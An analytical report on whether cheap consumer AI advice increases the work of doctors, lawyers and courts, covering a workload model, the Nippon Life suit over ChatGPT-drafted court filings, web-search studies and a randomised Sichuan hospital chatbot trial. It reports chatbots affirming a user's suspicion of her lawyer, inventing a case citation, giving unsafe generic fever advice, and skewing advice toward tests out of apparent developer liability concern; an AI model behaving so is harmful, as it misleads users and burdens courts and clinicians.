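# Does cheap AI advice raise the oversight burden on human experts?

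## What the oversight burden is and how to measure it

The oversight burden is the time experts spend checking, correcting, explaining or ruling on advice and documents that people got from AI. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer medical and legal questions at little or no cost. Some people act on the answers without consulting a professional, while others take them to a doctor, a lawyer or a court. Weinstock's *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?* (2026) cites a count by OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, that some 40 million people a day ask the chatbot about health. A small change in how many of them see a doctor, or in how long each visit lasts, would therefore mean a large change in doctors' work. It is harder to guess whether that work would increase or decrease, because AI answers can keep some people at home and send others to the clinic with a list of questions.

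*Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* (Sidiropoulou, da Ponte and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case based on patterns that recur in clinics. A woman whose small breast cancer was found on a routine scan could have breast-conserving surgery, but she arrives at the surgeon's office set on mastectomy because a chatbot's comparison of the two operations favoured it. In randomised trials that followed suitable patients with early invasive cancer for many years, those who had a mastectomy lived no longer than those who had breast-conserving surgery and radiotherapy. The surgeon therefore has to correct the patient's belief without knowing what she typed, what she left out or how long the conversation ran.

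Sidiropoulou and colleagues propose five steps. The clinician asks whether the patient used AI, reconstructs what she asked and understood, and classifies the output as general education, a prediction about her, a recommendation or an instruction. The clinician then checks which clinical facts the chatbot lacked and returns the decision to the consultation. Here the surgeon would have to find out whether, by "safe", the patient means longer survival, less risk of the cancer returning in the breast, no second operation, or relief from worry. This takes the surgeon's time whether or not the patient still chooses mastectomy.

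Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against her insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, in January 2024, and a federal court in Illinois permanently dismissed her case. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her that the release she had signed ruled that out. According to Nippon Life (2026), the complaint in the insurer's later lawsuit against OpenAI, she uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. The output supported her suspicion. She fired her lawyers, began representing herself ("pro se" in US courts), and filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen the case. She followed it with 21 more motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements. The judge refused to reopen the case, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". In a second suit she filed 44 motions and similar papers, and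 14 requests for the court to accept a fact without proof.

All this is the insurer's account, and its suit was still undecided in October 2026, when Kalish discussed it in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026). But the complaint gives a fair idea of what the work involves. One of Dela Torre's court filings relied on a decision called *Carr v. Gateway*. The insurer's side looked up the citation and found an overtime dispute and a discrimination claim in that part of the volume, but no such case. Nippon Life puts its total costs at about $300,000, which would buy 600 hours of its own lawyers' time at an assumed rate of $500 an hour.

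### Terms

Both people used consumer AI, meaning chatbots that members of the public use without a professional in between. If a hospital chose a chatbot, connected it to its own services and monitored its answers, that would not be consumer AI, even if the underlying model were identical. Sidiropoulou and colleagues make the same distinction, based on who deploys the system and who is accountable for it.

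Expert verification means that a qualified person judges whether advice is right for the case at hand, not only whether it is true in general. Another of their hypothetical patients has a temperature of 38.1 °C ten days after her first chemotherapy. A chatbot advises her to drink fluids, take something for the fever, rest, and see a doctor if she gets worse. This would suit most people with a fever, but it is dangerous for her because the treatment has depleted the white blood cells that fight infection. Nothing in the exchange prompted her to mention the chemotherapy. She reaches hospital eighteen hours later with bacteria in her blood and falling blood pressure.

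Medical and legal advice are credence goods, services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) attributes the problem to experts knowing more than their customers about what the customers need. A car owner can sometimes inspect the replaced part and see that it was broken, but a patient who recovers seldom learns whether she needed the treatment. A chatbot's medical or legal advice is also hard to judge, so people cannot reliably pick out the bad answers and take only those to an expert.

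AI advice is a substitute for an expert if people use it in place of one, and a complement if using it makes them want an expert more. It can be a substitute with one user and a complement with another.

Latent demand covers the problems that people have but do not take to a professional, because of cost, delay or not knowing that they could. Weinstock, for example, asked ChatGPT about worrying blood results that she read at a weekend, when her doctor was offline. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) reports on a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that treats such use as a sign of poor access to care more than of a liking for the technology. Price and mistrust also keep people away. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes expert markets in which overcharging deters customers, and suggests that generative AI could widen access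 by cutting costs and frictions. These people complicate any count of experts' work because they were not already clients, so a chatbot that settles their question takes no work from experts, while one that sends them to an expert adds a case.

### Three factors

A simple identity keeps these effects apart:

**burden = N × s × t**

N is the number of people who think they have a problem, s is the share of them who take it to an expert, and t is the number of expert minutes each of those people needs. Multiplying the three gives the total expert time these people use, including time they would have used anyway, so the effect of AI advice is that total minus what it would have been without the advice. Timing only the minutes spent on the chatbot's answer would be misleading, because a doctor might spend three minutes correcting it but save four on taking the history.

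AI advice raises N when someone learns from a chatbot that a symptom may matter or that a landlord's letter can be challenged. It lowers N when it prevents a problem, for instance by flagging an unfair clause before a tenant signs. Clinics and courts record neither event, which makes N the hardest factor to observe.

The share s can also rise or fall. Sidiropoulou and colleagues cite an evaluation of 908 real medical queries in which 97% of chatbot responses advised seeing a professional, though a user may well skip that line in a long, reassuring answer. In one of their scenarios, a chatbot directs a chemotherapy patient who is short of breath at night to the emergency cancer line, and the patient calls within the hour. In the other direction, Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, discusses an argument by the physician Joel Selanikio that AI has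 sped up an older habit of bypassing doctors, which began with over-the-counter drugs and search engines. A hospital trial in *Directional AI Advice* (2026) found no sign that a chatbot replaced visits.

The factors also affect one another. When the woman with the fever lowered s for a night, a problem that could have been handled in a phone call of a few minutes became an emergency admission.

The case that t increases starts with disagreement. 经济观察报's *先问AI再看医生* (2026) ("Ask AI first, then see the doctor") reports an August 2026 survey of 1,333 people in China, in which 69.7% said they take AI advice along to their doctor. Some patients ask why the doctor's view differs from that advice, so the doctor has to explain the disagreement as well as the diagnosis. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends keeping what is correct in the AI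 material, naming the specific defect, adding the missing context and explaining how that changes the options. This is sensible advice, but following it takes longer than simply giving a diagnosis.

The best evidence for a fall in t comes from a different kind of tool, a study chatbot called AMIE. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients talked to AMIE before seeing their doctor. Ten of the doctors said in interviews that visits moved from gathering data to verifying it, and that patients arrived organised. The same doctors said that patients who had searched their symptoms with other online tools brought "dissonant pieces of information", so the saving may not carry over to consumer AI. Sidiropoulou and colleagues expect workload to rise in some ways and fall in others, and they class the claimed efficiency gains as unproven practice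 experience. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* is a protocol for two trials that will time consultations. It allows for either result, since informed patients may ask more questions or need fewer basic explanations.

In court, t is the number of papers a litigant files multiplied by the minutes each one takes. A chatbot can raise t by greatly increasing the number of papers, even if each one is easy to dispose of.

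To see how the factors combine, suppose that before chatbots, 1,000 people thought they had a problem, 30% of them saw an expert, and each took 10 minutes of the expert's time.

| | N | s | People seen | t (minutes) | Total minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 10 | 3,000 | |
| Burden rises | 1,200 | 28% | 336 | 11 | 3,696 | +23% |
| Burden falls | 1,100 | 22% | 242 | 10.5 | 2,541 | −15% |

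In the rising case, a smaller share of people see the expert, so someone who surveyed only s would conclude that AI was replacing professionals. But the expert has 36 more people to see and spends a minute more on each. The burden is the product of N, s and t, so it rises by 23% (1.2 × 0.93 × 1.1 = 1.23). Modest increases in N and t can therefore outweigh a real fall in s, which would have to drop below 23% to offset them in this case. In the falling case, the break-even share is about 26%, and the actual share is well below that, at 22%.

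Experts' own impressions of the time per case, t, can mislead because experts see only the people who come. Suppose half of the 300 baseline patients are easy cases that take 5 minutes and half are hard cases that take 15. If chatbots settle 75 of the easy cases, the average visit grows from 10 minutes to nearly 12. Doctors will report that patients have become more time-consuming, even though no individual case takes longer and total work has fallen by 12.5%.

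### Demand, workload and unchecked advice

People who argue about AI and the professions often confuse three claims, any of which can be true without the others: more people want experts, experts have more work, and more advice needs checking.

Demand is how many people want an expert's help at the current price and waiting time. Workload is the number of minutes experts spend working. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in Dela Torre's case. Her own demand for lawyers fell to zero when she fired hers, but the opposing lawyers had more work than before.

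Neither figure includes the unmet need for checking. In the table, 700 people never see an expert at baseline. That number rises to 864 when the burden goes up and to 858 when it goes down. Many of these people will have had a good answer, and some would have done worse with no advice, but the woman with the fever also spent eighteen hours in this group. A hospital manager who saw only the 15% fall in minutes would not know that 158 more people were dealing with a problem without an expert.

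There is an economic reason to expect this group to grow. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task and the cost of having a human verify the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge quickly lower the cost of automation, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts keep the cost of verification high. In the model, people still use AI despite this gap, but they don't verify its output, and hidden risks accumulate. The argument is about AI agents doing economic work, but it applies reasonably well to a free chatbot and an expensive specialist.

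### Who absorbs the extra minutes

Suppose demand rises from 3,000 minutes to 3,696, as in the table's second row. The observable effects then depend on how the profession rations its time.

For lawyers who charge by the hour and have hours to spare, the extra 696 minutes are income that their clients pay. Some clients will decide that having a lawyer review a chatbot's draft isn't worth the fee, which brings s back down. An opposing party can't avoid the expense this way. Nippon Life, for example, had to pay its lawyers to answer papers it hadn't asked for.

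Many clinics work with fixed slots and a queue. If visits lengthen from 10 minutes to 11, a clinic with 3,000 minutes available still records 3,000 minutes of work, but it sees 272 patients instead of 300, and 64 wait. If it keeps to 10-minute slots, doctors have to leave something else out of the visit. An 83-year-old patient in *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, asked about a planned AI tool for consultations, doubted that "five or ten minutes" was enough to go through everything. In such clinics, the burden shows up in waiting times and rushed appointments, or in doctors' unpaid evening work.

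Courts can't raise the fee for each filing or turn filings away. A litigant pays to open a federal case but not for each motion in it, and the judge has to rule on what is filed unless an order restricts that person's filings. OpenAI relies on this in its defence. In a filing quoted in The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, it argues that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT, and that whether her arguments were appropriate "was for the district court judge presiding over her cases to decide". The docket numbers in the insurer's complaint show that the court's record of her first case went from entry 37, her motion to reopen, to entry 94, the judge's refusal, in about three weeks.

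## Patients who looked things up before chatbots existed

The web gave patients easy access to medical information about twenty years before chatbots did, and researchers soon began studying whether people who looked up their symptoms saw doctors more or less often. These studies cover search engines, health websites and online test results, not AI, but they are still a useful earlier test because a web search, like a chatbot's answer, could lead patients either to stay home or to see a doctor.

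### What searchers say they did

Van Riel, Auwerx and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of Dr Google on doctor–patient encounters in primary care*, surveyed 718 adults in Flanders who used the internet for health information. They recruited them through Facebook, email, GP practices and street interviews. About 26% said that after a search they were usually or always more likely to see their GP than they had intended. About 14% said they usually or always dropped a visit they had planned.

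The percentages count people rather than visits, so they may not mean that s rose. Someone who searches every week and usually stays at home could cancel out several people who search twice a year and usually go. The frequent searchers in the sample were also more likely to drop a planned visit.

Most young people in France who looked up health information online said it did not change how often they saw a doctor. In *Use of the Internet as a Health Information Resource*, Beck, Richard and colleagues (2014) used a nationally representative telephone survey from 2009 and 2010, in which 474 people aged 15 to 30 had searched for health information online in the past year. Of these, 4.9% said searching had made them see doctors more often, 6.5% said less often, and 88.6% saw no difference. Yet 29.9% said they often searched instead of seeing a doctor. Both answers can be true if much of that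 searching was about questions they would not have taken to a doctor anyway. Poorer respondents were more likely to report fewer visits, and those in psychological distress were more likely to report more, but only 54 people reported any change.

*The Association Between Health Information Seeking on the Internet and Physician Visits* (Yigzaw, Wynn and colleagues, 2020) uses a much bigger sample, 18,197 people aged 40 or over in the Norwegian city of Tromsø who answered questionnaires in 2015 and 2016. Of the 9,071 who had looked for health information online and answered the questions about what they did next, 22.9% had decided at least once to see a physician because of what they read, and 23.1% had decided at least once not to. Half of each group, 11.5% of the searchers, had done both.

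Yigzaw and colleagues conclude from this near tie that searching slightly increases visits. They base this on odds ratios that compare search engine users with people who had used only apps, videos or social media, a group of just 298. Search engine users had 2.95 times the odds of deciding to go (margin of error 2.03 to 4.46) and 2.78 times the odds of deciding not to (1.92 to 4.18). The margins of error overlap almost entirely, so the difference is too small to support the conclusion.

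Their data on actual visits more clearly suggest an increase. At age 40, people who used search engines had twice the odds of having seen a physician in the past year, but by age 80 the odds ratio was only 1.07. About 80% of the whole sample had seen a physician, and doubling the odds from there raises the share only to 89%.

The Taiwanese evidence is weaker. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The Association Between Internet Use and Ambulatory Care-Seeking Behaviors in Taiwan*, found that people who spent more time online visited clinics more often. But they measured hours of internet use of any kind, not health searches. Their analysis covered 293 people, after they dropped incomplete questionnaires and matched the rest by age and sex. They recorded visits on a five-step scale from "never" to "several times a month", and each extra hour online per day was associated with an increase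 of only 0.04 of a step.

### Sick people do both

Even a large, precise correlation between searching online and seeing doctors would do little to prove that searching causes visits, because illness leads people to do both. Suppose that searching has no effect on visits. Of 1,000 people, 100 are ill and see a doctor six times a year, while 900 are well and go twice. If 80% of the ill and 20% of the well look things up online, the searchers will average 3.2 visits and the others 2.1. A survey would find that searchers make 1.1 more visits a year, but only because ill people are more likely to search.

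People in poor health search more for health information online. Bundorf, Baker and colleagues found this in the United States in the early years of the web (*Consumer Demand for Health Information on the Internet*, 2004). Wong and Cheung studied patients at a university clinic in Hong Kong (*Online Health Information Seeking and eHealth Literacy Among Patients*, 2019). Patients with chronic conditions or poor self-rated health looked up more kinds of health information, and 70% of searchers gave a new symptom or a change in their health as a reason.

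Researchers usually adjust for age, income and diagnosed disease. This helps, but a questionnaire that asks about diabetes and strokes will miss the person who found a lump last week. Seeing a doctor can also prompt a search, and 16.7% of the young French searchers often looked things up after a consultation. Searchers also tend to be younger and better educated, which biases the results in the opposite direction, so it isn't obvious in which direction the surveys err.

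The timing of doctor visits offers a partial check. Shim, Ailshire and colleagues (2018), in *The Health and Retirement Study*, followed 991 Americans aged 52 and over. Those who said in 2012 that they used health websites had made about 21% more doctor visits in the previous two years than otherwise similar people who did not. Over the next two years the gap was about 5%, which could easily be chance. A temporary illness that sent people both to the web and to the doctor would produce this pattern, and so would an effect of searching that wore off.

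People with diabetes were an exception. In both periods, those who used health websites made about a third fewer visits than those who did not, by the model's estimate for someone with none of the other four diseases it included. Diabetes requires daily decisions about food and medicine, so good information could plausibly replace some appointments. But only 98 of the website users had diabetes, and they may have been the ones already managing it well.

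### Cable laws, telephone wires and a coin toss

To get round the problem, a researcher needs what economists call an instrumental variable, which here means something that makes some people search more than others for reasons unconnected with their health. Suziedelyte (2012), in *How does searching for health information on the Internet affect individuals' demand*, used telecommunications law. Companies that lay internet cables have to cross public land, and only some US states gave them a right to do so or stopped local governments from blocking them. These laws don't affect people's health, so if people in states with favourable laws search more and also see doctors more, searching is a reasonable explanation.

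The data came from 16,677 adults in a national survey in 2003, 2005 and 2008. Those in the favourable states were about 4 percentage points more likely to have looked up health information online. Dividing the gap in visits between the two groups of states by this gap in searching gives an estimate that searching adds 4.08 visits a year. An ordinary comparison of searchers with non-searchers, adjusted for age, sex, race, education and marital status, gives 1.17 extra visits a year. The average person in the sample made 4.2 visits to doctors, nurses or other health professionals.

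The direction of this result is more believable than its size. An extra 4.08 visits would almost double the average, and the margin of error runs from roughly 0.3 to 7.9. The method also magnifies any flaw in the comparison. Four extra visits for 4% of people is a gap of only about 0.16 visits per person between the two groups of states. If the favourable states also had more doctors or better insurance, part of that gap would have nothing to do with searching, and dividing by 4% would multiply the error by 25. It is also odd that the estimate went up, because correcting for sick people being more likely to search should have lowered it if that were the main problem. Suziedelyte infers that, for reasons the survey did not record, searchers would otherwise see doctors less than other people do.

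In an earlier study, *Computerized Health Information and the Demand for Medical Care*, Wagner and Jimison (2003) also used instrumental variables but, by Suziedelyte's account, found a small fall in visits that they could not distinguish from zero.

The most convincing natural comparison comes from English maternity wards. *Mums Go Online* (Amaral-Garcia, Nardotto and colleagues, 2020) relies on the way early broadband slowed with distance. Most homes received it through copper telephone wires, which weakened the signal, so houses far from the telephone exchange had slow or barely usable connections. Engineers had drawn the area served by each exchange in the 1930s, for voice calls, and the boundaries were irregular. Two neighbouring areas of about 600 households each could therefore belong to different exchanges, one nearby and the other far away.

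Amaral-Garcia and colleagues compared births from 2000 to 2011 in pairs of neighbouring areas with similar residents. Nearly all the mothers in each pair used the same hospitals, whose staff earned the same salary whether or not they operated. Mothers on the side with better internet connections were 2.5% more likely to have a caesarean section, or about half a percentage point given a national rate of 21% to 24%. The increase was in planned operations, which a mother can ask for, and not in emergency ones, which doctors decide on during labour. First-time mothers, who have most to look up, accounted for the increase and were 6% more likely to have a caesarean.

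The extra operations cost the health service at least £6.5 million a year, and the researchers found no change in the health of mothers or babies. They had no record of what anyone read, so the link to online information is an inference. But it is a good inference, because the effect appears only among the mothers and the operations where information would matter.

A randomised trial avoids the selection problem. In *Primary care randomised controlled trial of a tailored interactive website* (2016), Little, Stuart and colleagues recruited 3,044 patients from general practices in southern England and had a computer randomly choose which of them could use a website called the Internet Doctor. The website asked about the symptoms of a cough, cold or similar infection and recommended self-care, a call to a nurse-led telephone helpline, or immediate medical attention. Over 20 weeks, patients with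 access saw a doctor in 15.2% of their infections, against 18.3% in the control group, and called the helpline in 2.4%, against 1.2%. For every hundred infections, the website therefore led to about three fewer visits to a doctor and about one more call to a nurse.

These figures come from patients' own monthly reports. Little and colleagues also checked the GP records, which miss some contacts, and found recorded consultations for 10.3% of the website group and 10.8% of the control group, which is not a meaningful difference. The website group had about half a day more of moderately bad symptoms, perhaps because the site encouraged them to take ibuprofen, but they were not hospitalised more often than the control group.

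### Test results that patients saw first

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law, requires health systems to release test results to patients electronically and without delay. Until 20 January 2021, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee held back its more sensitive or complex results for one to fourteen days so that clinicians could look at them first. From then on, patients could open a result before anyone had explained it to them. The date of the change was unrelated to how ill they were.

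Steitz, Sulieman and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Immediate Release of Test Results to Patients*, compared patients' behavior before and after Vanderbilt stopped delaying the release of some kinds of test results. The proportion of these results that patients saw before their clinician did rose from 10.4% to 40.3%. The median number of messages that patients sent to clinicians within six hours of reading one of these results rose from 77.5 to 146 a day.

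The study covered one hospital system and had no comparison group. Its "before" period was the first year of the pandemic, so some of the increase may come from patients returning to clinics or getting used to online messages. The researchers also did not read the messages. The rule change is still a plausible cause, because under the old rules many patients would have heard from the clinic before they saw the number, and had less reason to write. *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act* cites a survey of 249 clinicians elsewhere, 83.8% of whom said that patients called more after their institution removed its delays.

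In *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, a survey of 8,139 people at four US academic medical centres, 96% preferred to get results at once even if their clinician had not reviewed them.

Printing explanations beside test results at Vanderbilt barely changed how often patients sent messages, though it ought to reduce them if patients write because they can't interpret a result. In August 2024, Vanderbilt added a plain description of the test, a basic guide to reading the number, and a note that the clinic would be in touch if anything needed action. The change covered common blood and urine tests and some tests for infection. *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients* (Steitz, Guide and colleagues, 2025) examined 829,902 results that patients opened that year. A message followed within a day for 17.5% of results before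 the change and 17.3% after. The rate fell by 0.8 percentage points for tests ordered in primary care, but rose for infection tests ordered elsewhere.

### Which factor moved

The studies with a credible comparison measured different parts of the burden, which is one reason why they seem to contradict each other.

| Source of the comparison | Result | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| State cable laws (Suziedelyte) | 4.08 more visits a year per searcher, with a very wide margin | N × s |
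| Distance to the telephone exchange (Amaral-Garcia and colleagues) | 2.5% more caesareans | t |
| Random access to an advice website (Little and colleagues) | Doctor seen in 15.2% of infections, not 18.3% | s |
| Earlier release of test results (Steitz and colleagues) | Median daily messages up from 77.5 to 146 | N × s |

The advice website is the only case that separates s from N. Both groups reported infections at practically the same rate, about 29% to 30% of monthly questionnaires, so N was equal and the groups differed in what they did about the infections. In the cable-law study, more visits could mean that people found more problems or that they took more of the same problems to a doctor.

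There is some direct evidence that N rises. In the Leuven survey, 17% of respondents said they usually or always noticed further complaints after searching, and 30% said their worries grew. Early test results probably also add to N. In 2024, 64% of the results that Vanderbilt's patients opened were flagged as abnormal. Many flagged values are harmless, as clinicians know, but a patient who opens one at home may reasonably think something is wrong.

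The births belong under t because almost every English mother was already going to give birth in hospital. The web changed the care that some of them received, and this change is measured in cost rather than minutes. None of these studies timed ordinary consultations. Van Riel and colleagues interviewed nine Flemish GPs, and eight described positive effects: patients explained their fears more openly, and their research sometimes helped with the diagnosis. The ninth, who worked without a computer, booked a second appointment to check what the patient had brought, which at least doubles the number of visits for that problem.

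Only 27% of the searchers in Wong and Cheung's Hong Kong clinic had ever asked a doctor about something they found online. When they did, more than half the doctors showed slight interest or none. A doctor who ignores what a patient found keeps t low but leaves any mistake in it uncorrected.

### From a list of pages to an answer

A search engine lists pages and leaves the reader to work out which apply, whereas a chatbot interprets the symptoms or test result and often recommends what to do. This matters for s because Suziedelyte suggests that one reason for the extra visits is that medical information is hard to understand. Where that was the reason, a chatbot that explains the information should send fewer people to the doctor than a search engine did. The Vanderbilt explanations are weak evidence against this because they were the same for everyone who took a given test, while a chatbot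 can take into account the patient's age, medicines and earlier results if she mentions them.

The Internet Doctor was more like a chatbot than a search engine is, because users answered questions and received a recommendation. Its modest saving is a reason to think that AI advice can reduce visits for minor illness. However, its designers knew in advance which illnesses it would cover, tested it on several hundred people, and could send doubtful cases to a nurse. Consumer AI takes questions about anything, and its users may not have a nurse to call.

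The lesson from the maternity wards probably applies to chatbots with little change. Mothers who had more information to read asked for a different and more expensive kind of care, and a chatbot that compares two operations and favours one gives patients a more specific request to make. Doctors may also hear about AI advice more often than they heard about web pages. More than two-thirds of respondents in the August 2026 survey in China take AI advice to their doctor, compared with the 27% in Hong Kong who had ever asked about a search. The samples and questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but if even half of that gap is real, t will rise more with chatbots than it did with search engines.

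The selection problem applies equally to chatbots, so a survey showing that chatbot users see doctors often would be no more informative than the surveys of people who searched online. A hospital trial in Sichuan avoided the problem by randomly choosing which patients received a chatbot before their visit.

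## A hospital trial that gave patients a chatbot before their visit

In the summer of 2025, a public hospital in Sichuan province sent randomly chosen patients a link to a medical chatbot as soon as they booked an appointment online. In *Directional AI Advice*, the economists Yuyu Chen, Hongbin Li, Lingsheng Meng, Xinyao Qiu and Qingxu Yang analyse 17,676 completed visits to 179 physicians between 2 June and 3 July. Random assignment avoids the selection problem in most of the web-search studies.

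The hospital handles about 900 outpatient visits a day. Its patients are mostly rural, and 44% of those in the trial were farmers. Patients book specialists directly, without a family doctor's referral, and a visit lasts about nine minutes. A start-up had built the chatbot on a general-purpose language model. It asked patients to describe their symptoms, gave an assessment, and reminded them that their physician would make the decisions. The physicians did not know a trial was under way. The hospital supplied the tool, so it was not strictly consumer AI, but patients used it much as they would use consumer AI, with no professional in the conversation.

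### Why the economists randomised twice

The economists first split the physicians at random into groups of 117 and 62. They then gave the chatbot link to a random half of the patients who booked online with the 117, and to no patients of the 62. The 117 physicians had 5,828 completed visits from patients with the link and 5,838 from patients without it, and the other 62 physicians had 6,010 completed visits.

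If two patients see the same physician and only one has the chatbot link, the physician's habits cannot explain a difference between them. But a physician who hears several patients question an antibiotic in one morning might start prescribing fewer antibiotics to everyone, including patients without the link. The comparison would then understate the chatbot's effect.

If the 117 physicians had changed their habits, their patients without the link would have received different care from the patients of the other 62. The economists found no such difference in prescriptions, tests or return visits. As soon as the trial ended, the two groups of physicians practised alike again. Physicians apparently responded to each patient individually and did not change how they treated later patients, at least while fewer than one in ten of their online bookings involved the chatbot.

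### Warnings about medicines, few about tests

Patients used the chatbot before 998 (17.1%) of the 5,828 visits for which they had the link. Younger patients, men, people in formal employment and first-time visitors were more likely to try it. Four in five conversations consisted of one message and one reply. Two-thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them.

Patients mentioned a test in 8.5% of their messages and an ordinary medicine in 11.4%, but the chatbot mentioned each in more than 58% of its replies. The economists used another language model, GPT-4o, to sort the replies by whether they recommended the medicine or test and whether they included a caution.

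The chatbot attached a caution to 69.7% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, 87.6% for antibiotics and 90.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. A patient who asked only about a tight chest could easily come away with the name of a test and a warning about pills.

The economists attribute this pattern to developers' fear of legal trouble. If a chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, its developer may face a lawsuit, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary blood test. One objective of OpenAI's published guidelines for its models is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. The economists also sent 957 of the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3. When the models mentioned a test, they recommended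 it without reservation 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. For medicines, the figure ranged from 10% to 56%. The economists argue that the models' stance on medicines would not vary so widely between developers if it were based only on medical evidence.

That is a fair argument about medicines, but it weakens their case about tests. If disagreement between models is evidence of developers' choices, then near-total agreement on tests could well be evidence of ordinary medical convention. A chatbot cannot listen to a chest or press on an abdomen, so suggesting a test makes sense whether or not its developer worries about lawsuits. Some of the warnings about medicines may also be good advice, because Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe antibiotics.

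Not all chatbots are cautious about medicines. Si, Meng and Chen had simulated patients consult ERNIE Bot, made by the Chinese company Baidu. There were 384 consultations, all about asthma or unstable angina, according to a summary by the University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2025). ERNIE Bot recommended unnecessary medicines in 57.8% of them and unnecessary tests in 91.9%. It may have recommended medicines more freely than the hospital trial's chatbot because it was standing in for the doctor rather than preparing someone to see one. Both chatbots recommended tests readily, which matters more for a hospital's workload than why they did so.

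### Fewer prescriptions and more tests

The economists mainly compare visits with the link to visits to the same physicians without it, whether or not the patient opened it. Statisticians call the result an intention-to-treat effect. The comparison includes the 4,830 visits for which patients ignored the link, because leaving them out would undo the randomisation. For example, first-time visitors used the chatbot more, and patients' first visits during the trial ended in a prescription less often than visits in general (81% against 87%). Comparing users with everyone else would have attributed some of that gap to the chatbot.

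The next table gives the average for all visits to the 117 physicians, the effect of offering the link, and the estimated effect on patients who used it.

| Share of visits with | Average | Effect of the offer (points) | Effect on users (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16 |
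| A return to the hospital within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7 |

The changes followed the chatbot's advice, with fewer medicines and more tests. Spending on medicines fell by about 7 yuan a visit and spending on tests rose by about 6, though the rise could easily be due to chance. Total spending stayed at about 206 yuan, with a margin of error of roughly 14 yuan in either direction, so the trial could have missed a change of up to 7%.

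The fall in return visits is much less certain than the changes in prescribing and testing. It only just passes a lenient statistical test, and it no longer passes once the economists account for similarities among patients of the same physician. The economists also could not tell whether patients went to another hospital rather than returning.

To estimate the chatbot's effect on the patients who used it, the economists assume that the link made no difference to anyone who ignored it. Of every 1,000 patients with the link, 171 used the chatbot, and 46 fewer left with a prescription than would have without it. If all 46 were users, the chatbot reduced the share of users who got a prescription by 27 percentage points (46 ÷ 171). By the same calculation, 27 extra visits with a test per 1,000 patients amount to a rise of 16 points among users.

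This is a very large effect for a conversation that usually ended after one reply. The assumption behind it may also be slightly wrong, because the hospital sent a separate message encouraging patients to use the tool before their visit. Someone who read the message but asked a different chatbot would count as a non-user. If such patients lowered the prescription rate by one percentage point among the 829 who did not use the hospital's tool, that would account for about 8 of the 46 missing prescriptions, and the effect on users would shrink from 27 points to 22. The estimate also applies only to people who use a chatbot when offered one, and older patients used it less.

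The link had a much larger effect on the decisions of physicians who, in a survey after the trial, called the medical knowledge that patients pick up elsewhere "very helpful". Among their patients, it raised testing by 9.4 points and lowered prescriptions by 10.4 points. Among the other physicians' patients, testing rose by 0.7 points and prescriptions fell by 3.5 points.

The obvious explanation is that patients asked for what the chatbot had recommended and receptive physicians agreed, but this is an inference because nobody recorded the consultations. Physicians might also have ordered tests to protect themselves against patients who seemed well informed and ready to complain. The economists think this is less likely because the physicians who welcomed patients' input ordered most of the extra tests.

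### How the conversation changes

Patients' accounts make the first reading more plausible. For *More than Decision Support* (2026), Cao, Ji and colleagues asked 25 patients in China to keep a four-week diary of their chatbot use and doctor visits. One woman with an ovarian condition had always had an ultrasound and a test for one blood marker at her check-ups. After a chatbot suggested adding a sex hormone panel, she came to think it was necessary.

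Eighteen of the 25 said that chatbots helped them describe their symptoms clearly. A woman with an ear problem learned the typical signs of a middle-ear infection and suggested the diagnosis to her doctor. He asked whether she was sure she had heard a popping sound, examined her again and confirmed the diagnosis. A patient with gum disease arrived with questions about crown materials, chewing after surgery and discoloration.

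Chatbots also gave patients reasons to negotiate with their doctors. One woman's doctor recommended red-light and ozone therapy for vaginitis. After reading a chatbot's advice that one seven-day round was enough and that more could damage the tissue, she decided to ask for another medicine if the doctor proposed a second round. She raised this at a later visit, and the doctor agreed that it was reasonable. Another patient's doctor pressed her to schedule surgery, but she refused to do so that day because she wanted to consult the chatbot and her family first.

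A doctor may therefore save time at the start of the visit, when the patient explains what is wrong, and lose it at the end, when the patient has more questions and may want to discuss the treatment. Cao and colleagues did not time any visits, so we can't tell from the diaries which effect is larger. Their participants were 25 years old on average, and most were very comfortable with AI, so they may have been more assertive than the farmers in Sichuan.

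The surveys in Sichuan suggest the same split. Among physicians who answered the questionnaire, 27 of the 109 who had met patients with the link (25%) said their patients described symptoms very clearly, compared with 12 of the 62 who had not (19%). Forty of the 109 (37%) reported very smooth communication, compared with 19 of the 62 (31%). But physicians who had met patients with the link were 5.7 percentage points less likely to call their patients very compliant.

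Among patients who answered a survey after the visit, 83.3% of those with the link were very satisfied, compared with about 86% of those without it. Patients with the link were also less likely to say that communication had gone very smoothly, and 84.5% of them intended to follow the physician's advice fully, compared with about 90% of those without it.

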